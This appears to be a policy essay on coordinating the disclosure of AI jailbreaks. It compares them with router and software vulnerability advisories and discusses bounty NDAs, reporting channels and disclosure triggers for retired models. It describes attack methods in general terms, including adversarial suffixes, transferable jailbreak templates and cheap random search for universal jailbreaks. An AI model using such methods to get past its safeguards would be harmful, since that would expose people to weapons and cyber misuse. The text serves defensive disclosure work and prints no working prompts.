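A detailed advisory can be almost as useful to attackers as exploit code. For *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) used public information to write 28 exploit scripts for routers and cameras. They chose only flaws for which an average programmer could recreate the exploit in less than a day. Withholding the finished code for these flaws would have delayed an attacker by a few hours, though exploits for other flaws would take longer to recreate. Descriptions of jailbreaks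 raise the same problem now that AI systems can turn them into working attacks.

### What disclosure does to attacks and patching

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş studied attacks before and after flaws became public. They searched records of the files on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws. If such a file had appeared before the flaw became public, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

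"Before We Knew It," a 2012 study, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. The secret attacks had lasted an average of 312 days, which supports the argument that attackers may already know about a flaw before it is published. But the number of attacks grew after disclosure, by a factor of up to 100,000 in the most extreme case. Because attackers had already found all 18 flaws, the study doesn't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that nobody else knows.

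In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data on attacks against decoy computers to separate the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of patching it. On average, public flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without one. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks rose sharply and then declined.

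A likely explanation is that attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. A patch for a supported product can therefore endanger owners of an unsupported one with the same flaw, even if nobody publishes an advisory. Silvanovich's account suggests that this danger has grown.

Publication also speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that a vendor that had not yet released a patch became nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment once the flaw was public. This helps only if the vendor is still willing to write patches. The Lifesize case suggests that some vendors can change their minds about an old product, but the 2010 study doesn't show how often they do.

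The study of routers and cameras measured how many devices are left exposed. Tay and colleagues ran 54 exploits against emulated copies of the firmware, or built-in software, of 566 models from eight vendors. At least one exploit worked on 312 of the models. The team then used a search engine for internet-connected devices to estimate how many vulnerable ones were online:

| Vendor support | Vulnerable devices online |
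|---|---|
| Ended | about 1.88 million |
| Continuing | about 60,800 |

Of the 467 cases in which an exploit worked on a model, 328 were discovered after support for the model ended. Discoveries slowed only about three or four years after support ended. An owner who checks for known flaws on the day support ends will therefore miss most of the flaws that matter later.

These figures measure exposure rather than attacks. The study had no comparison group of flaws that researchers kept secret, so it can't show whether publication left the owners better or worse off. Some matches are also wrong. When the team checked 60 previously undisclosed cases by hand, 13 were false positives. But the search engine can't detect devices behind a home network's protections, so the total number still in use is probably much higher.

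### Whether advisories must list unsupported versions

If an advisory lists only supported versions, owners of older ones may think their versions are safe. The CVE Program's end-of-life process allows vendors to leave unsupported products out of a record that also covers supported ones.

A flaw in Netgear routers shows how incomplete the resulting information can be. Tay and colleagues combined their own tests with published reports and counted 15 models that might be affected. The final disclosure mentioned ten of them. Netgear patched one and left six others unpatched because it no longer supported them. Owners of the five models missing from the disclosure had no warning, although attackers could try the public exploit on those models too.

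Vendors reply that checking every old version would cost too much. On a security mailing list, Arnold (2022) asked whether anyone would expect Microsoft to test Windows 95 and its other old systems for every new flaw. Arnold considers being able to stop supporting old products an important part of maintaining software. A customer who needs the information can offer to pay for it.

Open Source Security proposes that everyone presume older versions are vulnerable until somebody shows otherwise. This takes the vendor very little work, because it doesn't have to test anything. Some alarms will be false, since a flaw may be in code that the old version never contained. But a false alarm about an unsupported product mainly encourages its owner to replace it, which is usually a good idea anyway.

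In January 2025 the Node.js project, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, tried to warn about its old versions by requesting CVE numbers for them simply because they were unsupported. Open Source Security (2025) described this as against the rules. That May, the CVE Program explicitly banned assigning a number for that reason alone. An old product needs a specific flaw to enter the CVE catalogue, so people can't use the catalogue as a complete list of unsupported products.

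### Government rules on unsupported devices

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to reduce the number of unsupported products in use. It requires manufacturers to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and to tell buyers when support will end. These duties apply from 11 December 2027, and mainly to products sold after that date, so they will do little for owners of old routers.

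The United States has no general minimum support period for consumer devices. In 2024, Federal Trade Commission staff checked the web pages of 184 smart products and, for nearly 89% of them, couldn't find out how long the manufacturer would provide updates. The government is stricter about its own equipment. In February 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to find and remove unsupported devices at the edge of their networks, such as routers and firewalls.

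Both approaches leave researchers free to publish flaws in old products, and try to make publication less dangerous by getting the products repaired for longer or removed sooner.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Both sides of the software debate focus on people who still use the product. A closed model that has been shut down everywhere has no users, so the debate gives no strong reason to publish or withhold a jailbreak for it unless the jailbreak also works on another model.

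Shared code is the closest parallel to jailbreak transfer between models. Of the 41 exploits that worked on at least one unsupported device in the firmware study, 13 also worked on a supported one. For four of these 13, the public reports named an unsupported device but not the supported one. In one example, researchers had reported a flaw in the unsupported Asus RT-AC68U router. The RT-AC58U, which was still receiving updates in 2024, had the same flaw. In the two routers' web server software, 60% of the functions shared more than 95% of their code.

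The CVE Program's rules give a flaw in shared code a single number, however many products contain it. This avoids the mistake of judging the flaw harmless to current customers from the older router's status alone. By the same logic, a jailbreak that exploits a filter the retired model shares with its successor is a flaw in a current product, so retiring the old model is no reason to end an embargo.

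The 13 out of 41 is not an estimate of how often jailbreaks transfer. The study covered a small group of vendors that reuse a lot of code, and the team chose many of its exploits because they were easy to recreate. Engineers can also compare two routers' code and often find the same faulty function in both, but nobody can yet do this reliably with two models, so somebody has to test the jailbreak on the other model.

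Software and models also differ in whom an attack harms. An attack on a router usually harms its owner, who can unplug it after reading an advisory. With a jailbreak, the attacker is often the model's user, and the victim may be someone who has never used the model and can't switch it off. A public warning about a jailbreak therefore protects people mainly if it leads the developer, or a business that offers the model, to change something.

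Rapid7 argues against silent patches because skilled attackers can learn about the flaw by examining the patch, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from defenders. But a developer can add a filter to a closed model without giving anyone a copy to examine. Attackers can still send requests to see what the filter blocks, though they learn less this way than they would from a software patch. Keeping the details private after a fix therefore makes more sense for closed models than for most software.

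Project Zero's "WontFix" rule also needs care when applied to jailbreaks. Under the rule, Project Zero publishes a flaw if the software vendor says it has no plans to fix it. One AI developer told FAR.AI the same about jailbreaks. But a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the other companies may need time to respond even if one refuses to fix it.

The CVE catalogue may not help much with jailbreaks. Its rules advise against counting the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. This seems to exclude many jailbreaks that get past a classifier. Others might qualify, since the rules also forbid excluding a product merely because it uses AI. A business that checks the catalogue for flaws in its chatbot could therefore miss a jailbreak that researchers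 have known about for months.

Open-weight models are the models most like unsupported software, because copies remain in use and the original developer can't repair them. CERT/CC advises that when a flaw affects many companies the vendor can't identify, publication helps to find them. A business that runs a public chatbot on an old open model is one such company. If it learned that the model had a serious jailbreak, it could add a filter, limit what the chatbot can do or move to a newer model. An advisory naming the affected model and the general weakness would be enough for the business to take those steps, although it might later need the exact prompt to check that its filter works.

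## What to release, to whom and when

Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders for jailbreaks that get their models to help with weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and give up the right to publish. Other researchers have to decide what to release, which is easier if they consider each kind of detail separately. They can send the prompt to the affected developers immediately and publish the results a few weeks later, but they should keep the harmful output private.

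### What researchers are free to say

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the reporting arrangements at five developers in August 2026.

| Programme | Who can report a jailbreak | What they may say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Nothing about any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | They may tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
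| OpenAI, biological weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Nothing about their prompts, the model's answers or their findings |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No programme for jailbreaks | No programme terms apply |

Neither NDA clause makes an exception for retired models. Anthropic's covers "even resolved" jailbreaks, and retiring a model does less to resolve a jailbreak than fixing it does, so a participant would struggle to argue that retirement ends the duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both state, in the same sentence, that the NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. The full agreement may still contain an end date, so participants should look for one and ask in writing if they can't find it.

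A model can leave a bounty programme long before it is retired. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. GPT-5.5 left the programme on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. The announcement doesn't release anyone who tested GPT-5.5 from the NDA. Someone who finds a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 now has a financial reason to try it on GPT-5.6, and the result of that test matters most in deciding whether to disclose the jailbreak.

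Some bounty programmes test classifiers more than models. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a round in which researchers looked for universal jailbreaks against classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. A classifier can outlast several models, so even an NDA that lasted until the model's retirement could end too early.

Anthropic's two programmes have nearly opposite rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because the suspension of Fable 5 gave the company a strong reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. There may also be a better reason. Software makers can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but biology has no equivalent fix. That would justify keeping prompts and outputs about biological weapons secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say that a jailbreak existed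 and that Anthropic fixed it.

The NDAs also bind only the people who sign them. The safety researcher behind the 23-model test kept the template private, but the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator independently found a similar approach and posted a prompt that worked on GPT-5.2. If only one of two finders signs an NDA, the agreement silences the more cautious one, and the other can still publish the jailbreak.

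Participants may end up with neither a reward nor the right to publish. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.5 programme, users of the forum Hacker News objected that people who had signed would have no recourse if the company rejected their submission. Anthropic's cyber programme, which leaves researchers the most freedom, pays nothing, although the company has written that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels could lead a malicious finder to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

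Before signing, a researcher can ask for the exceptions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. These would let participants tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak, and eventually describe their work in general terms. Companies sometimes relax such rules. Babu (2026) reports that in May Anthropic reversed its position and allowed users of its Mythos model to share information about cyber threats with others who might be exposed.

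### Reporting without a bounty

People who haven't joined a bounty programme can still report jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites reports by email, and the rules of its public security bounty give a second address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak is therefore slightly too strong in Anthropic's case, although an address to write to is a much weaker arrangement than a programme with deadlines.

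In the rules of that security bounty, which covers ordinary software flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and will never restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but asks them to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone about a flaw in its own systems. Jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one gets the same assurances, and the reporter should ask before sending the prompt.

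OpenAI's public programme is narrower. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the safety bounty it opened in March and refers researchers to its private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). It may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take a specific step to fix them.

Google directs people who find harmful content to the feedback tools in its products, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with this reasoning because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried the tools and found that a user can either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal. Neither tool lets the user describe the jailbreak or guarantees a response.

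Under SpaceXAI's bounty rules, researchers send reports about model behaviour to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent evidence of a universal jailbreak to that address and received an automated reply. In these cases the researcher isn't bound by an NDA but may have nobody to agree a publication date with. It makes sense to propose a date in the first message and record every attempt to make contact.

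### Reaching several developers at once

Reporting a jailbreak that works on five companies' models can require five forms, each with different questions. *FLARE-AI* describes an open-source tool of the same name that replaces them with one form. The reporter answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the form then asks only for details relevant to that type. Six fields are required. The tool produces a standard report, which the reporter can either download without sharing or send to several developers, coordinators and registries at once.

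Developers told the FLARE-AI team that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's name and version, the service through which the reporter used it and the reporter's location. In the team's survey of 12 reporting systems, most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. When a model is being retired service by service, these details also help the developer identify which customers are still exposed.

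The tool makes it easy to send a jailbreak to too many people. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, and several belong to organisations that keep databases of AI incidents. A researcher with a working jailbreak should at first send it only to developers and coordinators, and submit it to the databases after the embargo ends. The first message to an unfamiliar address can describe the problem and ask for a secure way to send the prompt.

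FLARE-AI can pass a report to CERT/CC, which can look for other affected companies and arrange a common publication date, as it did for the two jailbreaks that Cullen documented. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this a concrete first step, but the tool is new and companies can choose not to respond.

Jailbreaks can also be shared through the Frontier Model Forum, but its information-sharing agreement is between member companies, so an outside researcher would normally have to ask one of them to pass the jailbreak on. That could help a researcher whose NDA with one developer prevents them from contacting a competitor, if that developer agrees to pass it on. The public can't tell how much the members share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures.

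They also propose an independent clearinghouse to handle the whole process. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identities it had checked, and work with outside experts to grade each jailbreak against a common standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

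For retired models, the main advantage of a clearinghouse is that it could keep the jailbreak prompt and try it on each new model, as 0DIN already does with its own catalogue. The researcher may have moved on to other work, and the developer may have lost interest in the jailbreak after shutting the model down. A clearinghouse could also notice when one company has fixed a jailbreak that another has not.

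The proposal also has drawbacks. A collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and checking identities would exclude finders who want to stay anonymous. Developers would pay for the rewards, which might make the clearinghouse reluctant to criticise them. Charging them a fixed fee, whatever its verdicts, would reduce this problem. Until such an organisation exists, CERT/CC is the closest substitute.

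### What researchers have chosen to publish

Zou and colleagues warned the affected companies and then released their method and code. They argued that the attack was simple, that similar ones had already been published and that any dedicated team could have discovered it. The decision was easier to defend in 2023, when models were much less useful to attackers than today's are.

By contrast, the published results of the 23-model test include success rates for each model and the names of the general techniques, but not the prompt template or how it combined them. The template still worked on several companies' models, and the researcher reported it to the developers that could be reached before publishing. Developers and government AI safety institutes could ask for a private report.

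In that publication, the researcher reported how much each part of the template mattered but identified the parts by number instead of name. This is worth copying because it lets readers compare the models without learning what the parts were.

The researcher was still unsure how much detail was safe. All the techniques had already appeared in print, which was a reason to name them, but attackers could also use a table of success rates to find the models that are easiest to jailbreak. The benefit of publishing the table depends on whether it pushes the developers of those models to improve them before attackers make much use of it.

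Another risk is that a paper leaves out a jailbreak but releases code from which an expert could quickly build one. The template began as part of a research tool that wrote fictional transcripts of AI agents misbehaving, and turning it into a reliable jailbreak for one model took only two to three hours.

0DIN's *Public Disclosures* summarizes some of the jailbreaks 0DIN buys. Each entry gives a severity rating, a score and a few sentences on how the jailbreak works. This is meant to be safer than printing the prompt, but some summaries explain how the jailbreak disguises a request in enough detail that a reader could probably write a similar prompt. If the jailbreak still works on a live model, the same rules should apply to a summary that detailed as to the prompt itself.

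Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers post their prompts on X because of restrictive NDAs. Posting gives the finder credit and lets everyone else check the claim. But it gives developers no head start, so it is hard to justify when the jailbreak works on a capable model and few people have it.

### Matching the detail to the audience

The table gives a reasonable default for a jailbreak found on a model that its developer has since retired. It assumes the researcher has not signed an NDA.

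| Detail | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and test records | Every developer whose live models it may affect | As soon as the finder has confirmed that it works |
| Prompt, in confidence | Government testers, makers of filters and other vetted researchers with a specific use for it | After the developers have received it |
| Success rates, model versions and dates | The public | On a fixed date, even if some developers have done nothing |
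| General technique | The public | Once the affected closed services have blocked it |
| Exact prompt | The public | After a recent clean test, and only if it would give attackers almost nothing new |
| Instructions for causing serious harm | Only people who must assess or investigate them | No public release |

The developer of the retired model belongs in the first row even if the jailbreak seems to fail on its current models. The developer can test those models without their outer filters and, if it finds the same weakness, repair it before someone gets past the filters.

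Businesses that run chatbots on open-weight models can start with a general advisory. If one of them later needs the jailbreak prompt to test its filter, the researcher or a coordinator can share it privately.

### Four events that could trigger release

A researcher could agree to publish on a fixed date, when the developer retires the model, after the jailbreak fails in tests on other models, or when all affected developers have fixed it. Any of these can be too early to release some details, and some of these events may never happen.

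Software researchers rely on fixed disclosure dates because a developer can't postpone them by ignoring the report. But a jailbreak may still work when the date arrives, and there may be no patch that the public can install. A deadline is therefore a good way to decide when to release results, but not when to release the prompt.

Retirement is more useful as a warning that the researcher should finish testing and save the evidence than as the end date of a confidentiality agreement. It may come a week after the report or three years later, whether or not anyone has worked on the flaw. The agreement would also have to specify which service's retirement it meant, because the closing dates can be months apart. A developer that wanted to keep a jailbreak quiet could extend the agreement by keeping one small deployment running.

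When a jailbreak fails a transfer test, the result covers only the models and wordings the researcher tried, and it can go out of date. A developer's next model could be more vulnerable, as Gemma 3 was. The researcher should repeat the test shortly before publishing, and give more weight to the jailbreak's failure if somebody can explain it. If a developer has found and repaired the weakness, its next model is less likely to have it again.

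Delaying disclosure until every affected developer has fixed the jailbreak protects the most people in principle, but it lets the slowest company set the date, and a company that refuses to fix the jailbreak could keep it secret forever. Suppose five companies are affected and each has an 80% chance of fixing its models within 90 days. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five finish in time is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten companies, it falls to about 11%.

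Open-weight models are never fully patched or retired, because the developer can't change the copies that people already have. The researcher can give businesses that run public chatbots on these models a general warning and some time to add a filter, but will never know when they have all done so. That is a reason to release the results without waiting for every business, and to keep the exact prompt private while the model is in wide use.

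Combining the triggers works better than relying on any one of them. The results should come out on a fixed date, and a general account of the technique once the companies that run closed services have fixed the flaw. The prompt should stay unpublished until there is a clean test and an estimate that publishing it would add very little harm. The model's retirement alone should not trigger any release.

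### A suffix that fails on every live model tested

Suppose that in 2024 a researcher used a small open model to make an adversarial suffix that also jailbroke a commercial model. The developer has since shut down the commercial model everywhere. The researcher tries the suffix and several variations on the developer's current models, other companies' leading models and open models that businesses commonly use, and none of them works. The suffix still works on the small model, but anyone with a copy of that model can remove its safeguards without the suffix.

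The researcher should publish the results and may publish the suffix. An attacker targeting a live model would do better to search for a new suffix with the public method. Readers can use the suffix to check the experiment on the small open model, and makers of filters can add it to their tests. The researcher should tell the developers first and give them about a month to object, because they may know of a private deployment of the retired model or a closely related model.

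The paper should list the exact models, dates and number of attempts, and give the upper limit on the success rate instead of claiming that the suffix no longer works.

This decision covers one ordinary suffix. A researcher with thousands of suffixes, or a much better search method, should share them only with people who have a specific use for them, at least until tests show that they give attackers little that existing tools don't.

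The best argument against publishing even one suffix is that hardly anyone needs it. Nobody can repeat the main experiment, because the commercial model is gone, and most readers can learn what they want to know from the success rates. When the benefit is this small, even a slight chance that the suffix works on some untested model might outweigh it, since the researcher can't withdraw the suffix once it's published.

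This argument is strong enough that a researcher could reasonably leave out the exact string if the findings don't depend on it, but it doesn't justify a rule against publishing such strings. Other researchers need some real examples to find mistakes in earlier work, and a suffix that has failed a broad, recent test is among the safest available.

### A template that still works on other developers' models

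Suppose instead that the jailbreak is a written template for a retired model. It fails on all of the original developer's current models but works on models from four other companies. Two of those companies block it within a month. The third says it has no plans to do so, and the fourth makes an open-weight model that many businesses use in chatbots.

The researcher should keep the template private because the jailbreak still works on two other companies' models, and the original developer's progress protects only its own customers. All four companies should have received the full prompt and a publication date on the first day.

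A 45-day period would be reasonable. It is CERT/CC's usual deadline and the longer of the two deadlines that Anthropic will give software makers from 2027. Anthropic needed less than half that time to fix Fable 5 after the government acted. The researcher could extend the period if a company has to retrain its main model and shows real progress.

On the agreed date, the researcher should publish success rates for each company's models, the dates of the reports and fixes, and the third company's refusal. Naming the companies helps attackers choose a target, but customers can't protect themselves if they don't know which models are vulnerable. The researcher can help attackers less by combining the success rates for different subjects, so that the paper doesn't reveal which model gives the best answers about biological weapons.

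While the template works on the third company's service, the researcher should describe the technique to the public only in general terms, such as "a template that combines several known techniques." If that company later blocks the template, the researcher can describe the individual techniques. The template's exact wording should stay private because of the open-weight model, though businesses that use the model can ask for it.

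Supporters of full disclosure can reasonably reply that the company that refused has already seen the evidence and done nothing, and that a success rate in a paper is easy to dismiss. A public prompt would let customers and journalists test the service themselves, and might force the company to act within days. Keeping the prompt secret may also do little to hinder attackers, since FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search costs only $58.

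Whether this reply succeeds depends on what help the template gets from a model. If it gets only the kind of help with cyberattacks that attackers can already get from the same models with public jailbreaks, publishing it would add very little harm, and the case for release is strong. But the template in the 23-model test also produced answers about chemical and biological weapons, and FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models it tested. Attackers may have no equally good alternative for such requests.

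An independent tester could put most of the pressure of a public post on the company without giving attackers the template. CERT/CC or a government institute could try the template on the company's live service and publish the result under its own name. This would be slower, and the company might ignore the result too. The researcher would then have to accept that the jailbreak might keep working for months, which is a real drawback of keeping it private.

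### A transcript that contains weapons instructions

In the third case, the retired model gave what seem to be detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. The jailbreak no longer works anywhere, and the researcher wants to publish the transcript to show how badly the model failed.

The researcher should not publish the weapon instructions the model produced, because readers could use them without the model. The public report can give the model version, the date and the general type of weapon. It can also say how many answers independent experts considered seriously harmful, without identifying the correct ones.

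Removing the most dangerous details may not be enough. The write-up of the 23-model test contained no usable instructions, but it listed some of the headings from the models' answers, which show how an answer divides up the problem. If experts consider a transcript accurate, even the order of its steps could help a malicious reader, so an expert in the subject should check any excerpt before publication. If no such expert is available, the researcher should not publish an excerpt.

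The researcher also has to be careful about sending the transcript privately. If the developer still has its logs, its staff may be able to find the conversation from the account name and time, in which case the researcher doesn't need to send a copy. Otherwise, the researcher should get legal advice and ask the developer or a government body for a secure way to send the transcript. Even possessing some material, such as sexual images of children, can be a crime. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that FLARE-AI's team surveyed gave reporters guidance on that problem.

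The most serious objection is that outsiders can't check the claim, as in the dispute over Fable 5. The developer may understate the danger of an answer, and researchers and security companies may exaggerate it to gain attention. The instructions may also be wrong, or anyone may be able to find them in a library. If so, withholding them protects only the developer's reputation.

Experts whom both the developer and the researcher accept could settle most of this by reviewing the transcript confidentially. If they find that it adds nothing to ordinary sources, the public learns that the failure was less serious than it looked and still does not need to see the transcript.
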